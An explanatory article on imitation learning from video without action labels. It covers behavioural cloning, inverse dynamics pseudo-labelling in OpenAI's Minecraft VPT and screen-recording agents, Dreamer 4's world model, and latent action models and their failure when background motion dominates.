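# Learning what people want by watching them, without action labels

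## What does learning from watching involve?

Learning from observation means working out how to do something, or what a person wants, from a record of what that person did. In machine learning it is a branch of imitation learning, in which a system, called the learner, learns a task from examples instead of from a score or hand-written rules. The person being watched is called the demonstrator, whether or not they mean to teach anyone. Ordinary imitation learning gives the learner both the situation the demonstrator faced at each moment and the command they issued, such as a steering angle or a key press. Learning from observation gives it only the situations, usually as video. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* that humans often learn tasks from others this way, without ever knowing which muscle commands they used.

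### Four things to learn from one recording

Suppose a camera records a person who crosses a kitchen, opens a cupboard, hesitates and closes it again. A learner might extract the person's movements, such as their path across the floor and the way they swing the door. It might extract a policy, a rule for choosing what to do next, which would let it behave the same way. It might infer the person's immediate goal, perhaps finding a mug. Or it might infer lasting preferences, such as a liking for tea or a dislike of clutter, that would still hold on another day and in another kitchen.

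A perfect trace of the movements records only where the hand was in this kitchen on this occasion. A policy also has to work when the door sticks or the handle is on the other side. Even a complete count of the positions visited can fail to identify the behaviour. Torabi and colleagues give the example of two agents that circle a ring at the same speed in opposite directions, and so spend the same share of their time at every point. A cupboard door likewise passes through the same angles when it opens and when it closes, so a learner has to attend to the order of events as well as the positions.

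A policy can work without representing the goal. It could reproduce the whole routine, including the hesitation, without representing a mug. If a mug were in plain view on the counter, the demonstrator would presumably pick it up, while the policy might still go to the cupboard. Psychologists call the reverse case emulation, which *Social learning in humans and other animals* defines as an observer learning only the goal and finding its own actions for reaching it, typically by trial and error. Imitation also keeps the sequence of actions, though not all of it. Lopes, Melo and colleagues note in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms* that nobody repeating a spoken sentence would normally copy the speaker's cough. Whether the hesitation at the cupboard is incidental, like the cough, or part of the method depends on what the person was trying to do.

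Knowing a person's goal doesn't settle their preferences either, because one goal can serve another. Lopes and colleagues give the example of someone pushing a switch, who may intend to move the switch or to turn on a light. The person in the kitchen may want to look in the cupboard, find a mug, make tea and look after a guest, all at once. A learner that correctly infers "looking for a mug" still cannot predict what the person will do if the kettle is broken, because a thirsty person and a polite host would do different things.

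### The vocabulary of the problem

The state is everything in the situation that affects what happens next, including the angle of the door, the person's posture and grip, and the contents of the shelf. An observation is the part of the state that a particular viewer sees. While the door is shut, nobody sees the shelf. Once it opens, the person sees the shelf, but a camera behind them may see only their back, so the learner and the demonstrator can have different observations of the same state.

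An action is the command that a body issues, such as the signals to a person's muscles or a torque at each of a robot's joints. An action label is a record of that command. The kitchen camera records the effects of actions, such as a moving arm, but not the commands behind them, so the learner has to guess those.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) denotes a policy by π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. Part of the demonstrator's policy might be to reach for the handle when the cupboard is shut and no mug is in sight. A reward function, r(s, a), assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A simple reward function for the kitchen would give a large positive number for having a mug in hand and a small negative number for every step walked.

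Two standard families of methods use these pieces differently. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observations before it. It adjusts the policy to maximise the sum of log π(a | h, g) over all the recorded moments, which makes the person's actual actions as probable as possible. Ordinary cloning cannot learn from a clip without action labels because the formula requires the action, a. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible, then uses reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error against a reward, to find actions that score well. A reward for having a mug would explain why the person crossed the room, opened the door and, if the shelf held no mug, closed it again. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, call this inference ill-defined because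 many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a problem covered in its own section below.

Both approaches must handle distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets when it acts. If every training clip shows the cupboard from straight ahead, a robot that stops half a metre to the left has a view that no clip contains.

### Why small errors grow

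A cloned policy causes some of that shift itself. During training, every observation comes from the demonstrator's behaviour, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next frame. Once the policy acts alone, its mistakes change what it sees next. For example, the robot might stop short of the cupboard, see it from an unfamiliar angle, reach badly and knock the door, leaving a scene even less like anything in its data.

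*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out the classic bound on the mistakes made by a policy that imitates a demonstrator. Let ε be the policy's chance of a mistake in the situations that the demonstrator meets, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If a mistake didn't affect later steps, the policy would make about Tε mistakes. But the first mistake can put the policy in an unfamiliar situation, where it may err at every remaining step, of which there are up to T. Since the first mistake can fall on any of T steps, with an average chance of at most ε each, the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the policy would make about 0.1 expected mistakes in the first case and as many as 10 in the second.

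Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. Under suitable conditions, the extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This u is small for a robot that stops short of a cupboard, since one more step corrects the mistake, but not for one that drops a mug. DAgger needs an expert who is available to answer during training, so recordings alone are not enough.

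Without an expert to consult, how far the learner falls short depends on the kind of action. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth comes partly from how researchers had trained and analysed cloning. The shortfall grows only in proportion to T if training uses the logarithmic objective given above, the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy with one rule for all steps. If the total reward at stake also stays fixed as tasks get longer, the shortfall does not depend on task length.

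That reassurance applies best to discrete choices, such as which key to press. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that it depends on a standard of accuracy no learner can reach when actions vary continuously, as the force of a hand does. They prove that on some problems, a smooth, deterministic imitator's error when it performs the task exceeds its error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. When it doesn't, every method that learns only from the recorded demonstrations has this problem in the worst case. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem, and in some systems, changing the form of the policy does too. One such change is action chunking,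 in which the policy predicts several actions in a row from one observation and carries out some or all of them before it observes again. Virtually all leading robot policies now do this, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that in stable systems, long enough chunks keep the error from growing with the length of the task, but researchers still disagree about why chunking helps in practice.

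These results all assume that the learner has the demonstrator's true actions. A learner given only video has to guess them, and its wrong guesses add to ε before it acts.

### What video offers and what it leaves out

Video is attractive because there is so much of it. To record robot actions, somebody has to steer a robot through the task. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that this also involves setup, calibration and resetting the scene after each attempt, and that some recordings have to be thrown away. People can film themselves cooking without any of this. *HumanNet* (2026) describes a collection of one million hours of human video. Recovering actions from such footage requires accurate hand reconstruction and camera tracking, which rules out much of it. In *Ego4WAM* (2026), which trains robot models on first-person video, 12,000 hours of the video had usable action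 labels.

Collecting more video does not make up for information the camera never records, which includes more than the action commands. A frame shows fingers around a handle but not how hard they pull. Gao and colleagues note that an image can reveal an object's shape while its mass and friction remain uncertain. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) adds that human video lacks proprioceptive context, the body's own sense of where its joints are.

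Goals are missing too. Some videos have captions, but *HumanNet* lists ambiguous labels and inconsistent task boundaries among the faults of large collections, and it is hard to say at which frame "getting a mug" begins. Beliefs are even harder to detect. The person may have opened the cupboard because they wrongly thought the mugs were there. A learner that ignores beliefs could conclude that the person wanted to open and shut a cupboard, since that is what they did.

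The alternatives that the person considered are the hardest part to observe, and they matter because a person's choice among possible actions shows what they intend. Lopes and colleagues illustrate this with a world in which either of two actions, A or B, leads from state X to state Y. If the demonstrator uses A, their model favours the goal "reach Y using A" over plain "reach Y", because the demonstrator could have used B and chose not to. Now suppose a mug stood on the drying rack and the person walked past it to the cupboard. The walk is evidence that this mug would not do only if the person noticed it, and the video shows the rack whether they did or not.

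### Watching, asking, testing and being taught

Passive observation means watching recorded or live behaviour without asking, testing or changing anything. A learner allowed to ask questions can say "What are you looking for?", and the answer might settle something that hours of footage would not. DAgger also uses queries, but they are about actions rather than reasons. A learner allowed to run tests can intervene, for example by leaving a mug on the table to see whether the person still goes to the cupboard.

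People act differently when they are teaching. A teacher may open a door slowly and point at an empty shelf, or guide a robot's arm through a motion so that the robot can record its own joint angles and torques. Someone who has forgotten about the camera does not choose actions to help the viewer understand. A method that assumes demonstrations are meant to teach can therefore mistake incidental actions in ordinary footage for deliberate signals.

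Many methods that learn from passive recordings also let the learner practise with its own body. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018), the learner first tries out actions to find out what they do, then watches the demonstrator. This practice doesn't disturb the demonstrator. By practising, a robot can learn which command closes a cupboard door, but not why the person closed it.

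### From recorded actions to web video

Imitation learning developed using data that included the demonstrator's actions. Foster and colleagues name Dean Pomerleau's work on autonomous driving in 1988 and Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's on helicopter flight in 2004 as classic applications. Vehicles suit this approach because they can log their own controls. Inverse reinforcement learning, which took shape in work by Stuart Russell and Ng around 1998 to 2000, also usually assumed recorded actions. By 2002, some roboticists had taught humanoid robots to copy human arm movements without recorded actions, using data from sensors on the demonstrator's body. Later researchers used visual markers and motion capture. Such equipment measures movement cleanly but doesn't help with videos that strangers have already posted online.

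Better image recognition made raw video usable, and Torabi and colleagues cited YouTube tutorials as a motive for their 2018 method, which infers the missing actions and then learns to copy them. Their 2019 survey sorted methods by whether they learn a model of how actions relate to changes in the world. By 2025, Burnwal and colleagues found that many newer methods no longer fitted that scheme. The scale had also grown, notably with Video PreTraining, a 2022 OpenAI project that inferred action labels for online Minecraft videos. Robotics has since moved towards web-scale human video, and *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* groups current methods by what they extract from it: compact codes that stand in for actions, predictions of what happens next, two-dimensional cues in the image, or three-dimensional structure.

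## Can the missing actions be filled in?

One way to use behavioural cloning on video is to guess the missing actions. When a Minecraft player's view swings left between two frames, the player almost certainly moved the mouse left. An inverse dynamics model automates this guessing by assigning a probability to each action that could have led from the situation before a moment to the situation after it. Researchers train it on a small set of recordings that include the actions, usually from people they pay to play or work while software logs their keys. The model then labels a much larger collection of video, and behavioural cloning treats these pseudo-labels as recorded actions.

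### What the guess depends on

A forward model instead gives T(s' | s, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s'. (T here stands for transition, not the length of a task as above.) Zhu notes that a policy, a forward model and an inverse model are all conditional distributions of one joint distribution, so a policy and a forward model together determine the inverse model.

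The derivation is short. Suppose the people who supply the labels follow a policy π. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, write the probability of being in state s, taking action a and arriving in s' as

p(s, a, s') = p(s) π(a | s) T(s' | s, a).

Dividing by the probability of seeing s followed by s', whatever the action, cancels p(s) and leaves

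p(a | s, s') = T(s' | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b T(s' | s, b) π(b | s),

where the sum runs over every possible action b. The denominator is the same for all actions, so p(a | s, s') is proportional to T(s' | s, a) π(a | s). Each guess combines how well an action explains the visible change with how often the labellers take that action in that situation.

When only one action can produce the change between two frames, the labellers' habits don't affect which action is inferred. Morin and colleagues use a maze in which an agent moves one square at a time and never walks into a wall, so if it moves one square to the right, the action must have been "right". If the agent did push against walls, "left" and "down" would both leave it in place in the bottom-left corner, and no pair of frames could show which action it took.

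Suppose a screen recording shows a web page scrolling down by one screen, which either the space bar or the Page Down key can do. If people in the labelled set, when reading such a page, press space 45% of the time and Page Down 5% of the time, and otherwise do something that cannot produce this frame, then T is 1 for both keys and 0 for everything else. The probability of space is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. That figure reflects only the labellers' habits. If the people in the unlabelled videos use Page Down four times out of five, a model that always picks the more likely key will choose space and mislabel 80% of their scrolls. More labelled hours from the same labellers would only make the 90% estimate more precise.

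Even a slight visible difference helps. If space produced this frame 5% of the time and Page Down produced it 95% of the time, the probability that the key was space would fall to 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0475), about 32%, even though the labellers press space nine times as often as Page Down.

p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* infers key presses and mouse movements from ten screenshots taken over about two seconds. Its training recordings all came from Macs. According to a copy of its description on FriendliAI's *Dedicated Endpoints*, it can confuse the Mac's Cmd key with the Ctrl key that other computers use for the same shortcuts.

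Such errors matter little if the learner only has to perform a task, because scrolling with the wrong key still scrolls the page. But inferring what someone wants may require knowing which of two equivalent actions they chose. When the inverse model fills in that choice from the labellers' habits, the learner may attribute the labellers' preference to the person in the video.

If the labellers and the people in the videos behave alike, this problem disappears on average. Morin and colleagues show that if each label is drawn at random according to the inverse model's probabilities, cloning recovers the demonstrator's policy exactly, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. In the scrolling example, the learner would press space nine times as often as Page Down, as the demonstrators did. If the likelier label were always chosen instead, the learner would never press Page Down.

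### Trial and error as a source of labels

Torabi and colleagues' behavioural cloning from observation, the precursor of today's systems, needs no human labellers because the learner gets its labels by acting at random in a simulator. If it tries all actions equally often, π is flat and its guesses depend on T alone. It fits the inverse model only to the parts of the state that concern its own body, such as the angles of an arm but not the position of the target, so that the model carries over to new tasks. It then watches a demonstration, assigns the most probable action to each step and applies behavioural cloning to the labelled demonstration.

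They tested the method on four simulated tasks. A thousand random steps were enough for balancing a pole on a cart, while a four-legged "ant", whose state has 111 dimensions, took 500,000. The learner matched the demonstrator with the pole. On the ant, it came close to GAIL, a leading imitation method of the time that had access to the true actions. It did worse than its rivals at driving a car to a target on a hill. GAIL needed at least 40 times as many steps of practice to reach the same performance. The demonstrators were trained agents with the same simulated bodies as the learner, which made the missing actions easier to guess than they would be with people.

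Random practice works less well when interesting situations are hard to reach. In Minecraft, collecting a log takes about 60 consecutive presses of the attack button, so an agent that presses it half the time has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of succeeding on any given try. A learner that never collects a log gets no examples of what collecting one looks like. Torabi and colleagues also describe a version that alternates between acting with the cloned policy and retraining the inverse model on what happens. This gives the learner more varied experience, but only of situations that the policy can already reach.

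### Video PreTraining

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) avoided the exploration problem by paying people to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools in a world made of blocks. The team chose Minecraft because people had posted so much footage of it. Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" found about 270,000 hours of video. Many of the videos had a webcam picture or channel logo over the game, or showed a different mode of play. The team had workers sort 8,800 still images into clean and unclean, trained a classifier on their answers and used it to cut the collection to about 70,000 hours.

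Contractors, paid $20 an hour, played a modified copy of the game that logged their keys and mouse 20 times a second. The inverse model trained on 1,962 hours of this play. On contractor recordings held out from training, it predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movements (R² = 0.97). Nobody could measure its accuracy on the web videos directly, since those had no true labels.

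The inverse model takes in 128 frames at once, a little over six seconds of video, and predicts an action for each. To label a long video, the researchers slid this window along and kept only the predictions for the middle 64 frames, so nearly every prediction used at least a second and a half of video from both before and after the action.

A policy has to choose an action without seeing what comes next. Whether a player at the mouth of a cave will go in depends on what they are after, how much food they have left and perhaps how brave they feel. An inverse model can see the next frames, and if they show the cave walls closing in on both sides, the player pressed "forward". Baker and colleagues argued that the mechanics of a game are much simpler than the range of things people do in it, and found that the inverse model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy trained on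 the same recordings.

Morin and colleagues later tested the reasons separately. In their mazes, a very simple inverse model reached perfect accuracy with enough data, while an equally simple policy never did, because a policy has to encode the whole route. In an open grid where "right" and "down" were equally good, a demonstrator who chose between them at random made the policy hard to learn but not the inverse model, since the next position always revealed the action. When the goal moved between maze runs, a policy without the goal as input failed even after training on every possible move, whereas an inverse model did not need that input.

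Morin and colleagues tested 16 small video games and found that pseudo-labels far outperformed direct cloning in nine and brought modest gains or none in the rest. The gains tended to be larger in games where the character moves only on command than in those with momentum, gravity or moving platforms. The researchers also assumed that the unlabelled videos show expert play of the same task the learner must perform, which a web search doesn't guarantee.

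### What the Minecraft agent could do

Baker and colleagues trained a policy with half a billion parameters on the 70,000 hours of pseudo-labelled video, which took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. An early version did nothing in as many as 95% of frames, compared with 35% for people. Removing frames with no action from the training data reduced the problem.

The finished policy chopped down trees, swam, hunted animals and climbed by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under itself. It also made crafting tables, the workbenches needed for most of the game's tools, but it made only 0.19 an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. Part of that gap may reflect the aims of the players in the videos as well as the policy's skill, since someone filming their fortieth hour of a game has little reason to make another crafting table.

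Further training on narrower data helped. The researchers picked out about 3,000 hours of web video in which players had just started a new world, and labelled the actions with the same inverse model. After cloning from these videos, the policy made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and about six times as many planks as before, but gained no new skills. After training on about 420 hours of contractors building a simple house, with true action labels, it made 59 times as many planks as before and began to make wooden and then stone tools.

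The team then used reinforcement learning to train agents to get diamonds. An agent that started from the general policy learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never to smelt the iron. One that started from the policy trained on early-game videos made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of games, respectively. An agent with no video training earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

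*Agentic World Modeling*, a survey, credits the diamond mining to ["passive observation alone"]. 

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) leaves out the agent's practice, which took about 1.4 million ten-minute games, or some 27 years of continuous play. The agent learned skills by watching, and learned to combine them by practicing for a reward. Both were necessary. When the researchers removed a penalty for drifting away from the cloned policy, the agent got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it forgot its later skills before they had earned any reward.

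The labels were cheap. Baker and colleagues trained inverse models on different amounts of contractor play, used each model to label the early-game videos, and trained a policy to imitate the results. The policy crafted nothing when the inverse model had fewer than 10 hours of labelled play, and began making crafting tables at 50 hours. Beyond about 100 hours, there was little or no further gain. A hundred hours cost about $2,000, while the full labelled set cost around $40,000. They ran this test only on the smaller early-game collection, so 100 hours might not have done as well for all 70,000 hours of video.

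### Acting is not wanting

None of this required the system to work out what any player wanted. The cloned policy learned from thousands of people with different aims, and it had no input that said which aim applied. In the notation used earlier, it approximates

π(a | h) = Σ_g p(g | h) π(a | h, g),

an average over the goals g that players might have, given the history h. If 60% of the players who reach a certain tree want wood and the rest are walking past, the ideal clone chops at the tree 60% of the time. Once it has started chopping, the history makes "wants wood" more likely, so it will tend to carry on. Good prediction therefore rewards some implicit tracking of goals. But the policy outputs only actions, and the same action probabilities could come from many different sets of goals.

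The inverse model labels actions well partly because it can ignore goals, as in Morin and colleagues' mazes. Its labels therefore add no information about goals beyond what was already in the video.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they could not ask the model to perform a specific task, although preliminary experiments with video captions made it weakly steerable. They set the diamond goal by writing a reward by hand. They worked backwards from the diamond pickaxe through everything needed to make one and assigned points: 1/8 for each log up to eight, 1 for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for each diamond pickaxe. They also rewarded coal and torches because they expected a human player to find them useful, but the trained agent rarely placed the torches or burned the coal. The experiment shows that skills learned from video make a given goal much easier to reach, but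 Baker and colleagues did not test whether the goal itself could be learned from the videos.

### Dreamer 4

A newer approach does not fill in the missing actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent built around a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a video from earlier frames and actions. The network therefore learns the forward term, T, instead of the inverse. The agent then practises inside the predicted video and does not play the real game until its final test.

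Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of OpenAI's contractor recordings. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without any practice in the game itself. The best version of OpenAI's agent trained under the same restriction rarely progressed beyond making sticks.

Hafner and colleagues describe this as using 100 times less data, assuming that OpenAI's policy trained on 270,000 hours. But Baker and colleagues trained it on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28.

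One comparison complicates the case for pseudo-labels. Hafner and colleagues cloned a policy directly from the contractors' recorded actions, and it outperformed OpenAI's policy, which had learned from far more video with guessed actions. Baker and colleagues had found that contractor data was more useful for training an inverse model than for cloning directly. The newer clone also benefited from a better training method and from recordings selected for their relevance to the task, so the result doesn't show how much the true labels helped. It does suggest that choosing data well can make up for having much less of it.

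A separate experiment tested how many action labels the world model needs. The researchers trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied actions for only some of them, then compared its predictions with real footage. On a scale where 0% is a model trained with no actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, 10 hours of actions gave 53% on a pixel-by-pixel measure and 75% on a measure of image structure. With 100 hours, the scores were 85% and 100%. In another test, they supplied actions for the game's ordinary landscape but none for the lava-filled Nether or the End. The model still scored 76% and 80% in those regions, so it had learned what the keys do there without any labelled examples from them. These scores measure how well the model predicts video, and the agent that found diamonds had all the action labels.

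Its goals again came from outside the video. The contractor recordings include a log of game events, such as a player obtaining an item, and the researchers turned these events into 20 tasks with rewards. During the test, a fixed sequence of prompts took the agent from one task to the next until it reached diamonds.

### Agents trained on screen recordings

OpenAI's inverse model worked only in Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) trains a single model across many games and reports that it can infer actions in games it wasn't trained on, which makes it possible to label many kinds of gameplay video. According to its description, the released model, open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B*, used 267 hours of labelled data from 29 PC games. In robotics, *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) applies an inverse model to artificial robot video made from human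 footage. The model located the wrist less accurately than a direct reconstruction of the human hand did, so the researchers corrected the wrist position and kept the model's guesses only for the finger joints.

Ordinary computer work is a natural next step. People have posted many software tutorials, and the screen often shows what the user did. If a "K" appears in a text box, the user probably pressed the K key, but other actions change almost nothing on the screen.

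In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one model on 154 hours of logged screen recordings to detect when an action happened and of what type, and another to fill in details such as where a click landed or what the user typed. On held-out recordings, the detector found 76% of clicks and 80% of scrolls but only 8% of single key presses, such as Enter or Escape. Reviewers checked 500 of the filled-in actions from tutorials that the models had not seen and judged 66% to be correct.

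These imperfect labels were still useful. Lu and colleagues extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them, then on a smaller set of human demonstrations with reliable labels. The model succeeded 15.8% of the time on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks on a real desktop, compared with 9.3% for a model trained only on the human demonstrations. With half the video data, the success rate was 13.3%. The video-trained model scored 14.1% when limited to 20 steps and improved when the limit rose to 50, while the model without video training did not improve.

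The inverse model in *Watch and Learn* (2025) takes two consecutive screenshots and predicts the type of action, the screen coordinates and any typed text. Two screenshots are enough to identify most clicks, but not a copy command, which usually changes nothing on the screen until the user pastes the text, perhaps a minute later.

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* addresses this case with much longer stretches of video. The company trained its inverse model on 40,000 hours of contractor recordings, about 20 times as many as OpenAI used, and collected 11 million hours of screen video for it to label. The model first fills in the actions it is most confident about, then uses those to help fill in the harder ones. For example, seeing a paste can help it work out when the earlier copy happened. The company then trained a policy called FDM-1 on part of this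 video.

Standard Intelligence compared policies trained on guessed labels with policies trained on the contractors' true ones. The policies trained on guessed labels were better at hitting targets with the mouse and operating interfaces, presumably because they had much more video to learn from. They improved more slowly than the others on typing and verbal tasks, which the company attributes to noise from the inverse model. With less than an hour of driving data, FDM-1 also learned to steer a real car through turns around a San Francisco block, using arrow keys in a web interface.

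Screen recordings lack the user's reasons as well as their key presses, so Lu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 write the reasons. For each step, GPT-5 was given the inferred action, the screen before and after it, and a transcript of any speech from about a minute either side. It then wrote a short thought to precede the action, such as an intention to type a query into a search box to bring up results. Narration in a tutorial can make these guesses good ones. But GPT-5 had already seen the result of each step, and nobody asked the person in the video why they did it. If the person clicked something by accident, GPT-5 would presumably still write a sensible purpose, and the agent would learn it as the reason for the click.

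## Can actions be learned with almost no labels?

OpenAI's inverse model needed about 100 hours of play with recorded actions before its labels could train a good policy. A latent action model first learns a compact code for the change between two frames, in the hope that the code will correspond to the action. It needs recorded actions only at the end, to translate codes into commands. Very few are enough when the demonstrator causes nearly all the change in the video. In ordinary footage, other things move too, and the code may represent those movements instead.

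### Compressing the change between frames

Two networks are trained together. The inverse model receives the current frame, o, and the next frame, o', and outputs a code, z. Unlike the inverse models described above, it is trained without recorded actions. The forward model receives o and z, but not o', and predicts the next frame, ô'. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and real frames, ‖ô' − o'‖².

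If z could be any size, the inverse model could put the whole next frame into it and the forward model could copy it out. Designers therefore restrict z to a few numbers, or to one entry from a short list. Since the forward model already has the current frame, a small z is most useful when it records what changed. If a game character on a still background can move left, right, up or down, two bits are enough to describe the change, and they would identify the action.

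The trained inverse model then assigns a code to every step of the video, and behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict each code from what came before it. A small decoder learns which command each code stands for from a few labelled steps. For example, it might turn the policy's code 3 into the left arrow key.

Ashley Edwards and colleagues proposed learning latent actions in 2019, with limited success on simple problems. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced LAPO (Latent Action Policies), the version that most later systems follow. They trained it on video of expert play in the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark with program-generated levels. The codes often formed clusters that matched the true actions, even though the networks had received no labels. With about 200 labelled steps for the decoder, the policy outperformed a standard reinforcement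 learning method that had practised for 4 million steps. For comparison, a hundred hours of OpenAI's Minecraft recordings contain 7.2 million labelled steps, though Minecraft is a far more complicated game.

Google DeepMind's *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses latent actions to let a user control generated video. The researchers trained the model on 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games, with only eight action codes. A user supplies a starting picture, such as a sketch or photograph, and picks a number from 0 to 7, and the model generates the next frame. The numbers have no preset meanings, so a new user has to learn what they do by trying them. The researchers found that each number kept its meaning from one picture to another. This wasn't guaranteed, because the forward model also receives the current frame, so code 3 could have meant "left" in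 one scene and "jump" in another.

*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024) applied the idea to large robot models with a method called LAPA. The method trains a model that already handles images and language to predict latent actions, then trains it further on a small set of labelled robot movements. A version that learned its latent actions only from videos of human hands outperformed OpenVLA, a robot model trained on labelled robot data. The next section covers how codes carry over from human hands to robot arms.

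These successes don't explain why the codes should match actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves that a version of LAPO's training objective with an added entropy term recovers suitable action codes under certain conditions. Ordinary video breaks the condition that the demonstrator's actions account for the changes on screen, and much of the later research concerns this problem.

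### When the background changes more than the action

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analyse a latent action model simple enough to solve exactly. They treat each frame as a list of numbers and write the next frame as

o' = o + q + ε,

where q is the change that the demonstrator's action causes and ε is the exogenous change, which has other causes. (Here ε is a change in the picture, not an error rate as above.) Both networks are linear, so each of their outputs is a weighted sum of their inputs. If q and ε are uncorrelated with the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. A code made of k numbers keeps the k directions in which q + ε varies most, whatever caused the variation.

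Suppose each frame consists of two numbers, the position of a game character and the position of a banner behind it. At each step, the player moves the character one unit left or right at random, and the wind independently swings the banner three units left or right. The code is a single number.

If the code records the character's move, the forward model predicts the character perfectly but can do no better than guess that the banner stays put, for an average squared error of 3² = 9. If the code records the banner, the error comes only from the character and is 1² = 1. Mixtures of the two fall in between. At an angle θ, where 0° means the character alone and 90° the banner alone, the error is

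9 cos²θ + sin²θ,

which is smallest at 90°. Training therefore produces a code for the wind. Labels cannot rescue it afterwards, because the player moves left half the time whichever way the banner swings, so the decoder will be right half the time however many labelled steps it has.

If a gentler wind moved the banner by half a unit, a code that records the character would have an error of 0.25 and a code that records the banner would have an error of 1, so the same training would recover the action. A code of two numbers would record both movements in either wind, and a decoder could then pick out the action. But a policy cloned from those codes would have to predict the wind as well as what the player does.

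Random flicker in individual pixels does little harm because it adds equal variance in every direction, so the directions that varied most still do. A passer-by or a shaking camera is worse because it moves many pixels together. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, when such change was twice as large as the action's effects, it entered the code first, and no code length kept it out. Requiring the code to predict the true action as well, with labels for just 1% of the data, solved the problem.

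Zhang and colleagues also found that skilled demonstrators make latent actions harder to learn. If a player always jumps at the edge of a pit, the forward model can learn to predict the jump without using z, so z needs to record only the player's unpredictable actions. They recommend training on more random behaviour, which is awkward because much of the appeal of web video is that it shows skilled people.

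### The future background leaks into the code

In the gentle wind, the code ignored the banner completely. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, show that this is a special case. They separate what the demonstrator controls, s, from the exogenous state, ξ, so that a frame is some function h(s, ξ). Between two frames, s becomes s' and ξ becomes ξ'. The two parts of the change are then

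q = h(s', ξ) − h(s, ξ) and ε = h(s', ξ') − h(s', ξ),

which add up to o' − o. They prove that if exogenous change has some variance in every direction of the observation, no linear model that minimises the reconstruction loss has a code independent of ξ'. In other words, every optimal code contains some information about the future background.

An optimal code z must contain some information about ξ'. The forward model never receives the next frame, so it can get information about ξ' only through z. If z contained none, part of the remaining error would come from ξ', in directions that the forward model could correct if it had the information. An inverse model that included this information in z would therefore lower the loss.

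This result does not apply to the banner example because the wind never moves the character. A shaking camera moves both the character and the banner in the image, so the best code mixes the camera's movement with the player's. Lee and colleagues consider their condition natural for large collections of ordinary video, which contain many kinds of exogenous change.

They also tested LAPA's nonlinear latent action model on recordings of a robot arm. Each recording had an altered copy in which a simulated robot of a different design made the same movements. The researchers gave the inverse model an original frame and the altered version of the next frame, then gave the forward model the resulting code and the same original frame. The forward model's prediction looked like the other robot, which suggests that the code held more than the action. A code that held only the action should have produced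 the original robot in its next position.

They measured the match in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. The swapped result matched the original next frame 7.3 dB worse than an ordinary reconstruction did, which is roughly five times the squared error. It matched the altered next frame only 1.9 dB worse than an ordinary reconstruction of the altered video did. The forward model was evidently copying the future frame's appearance out of the code. However, robots in real videos do not turn into other robots between frames, so the test is better evidence that the code can carry appearance than of how much it carries in normal use.

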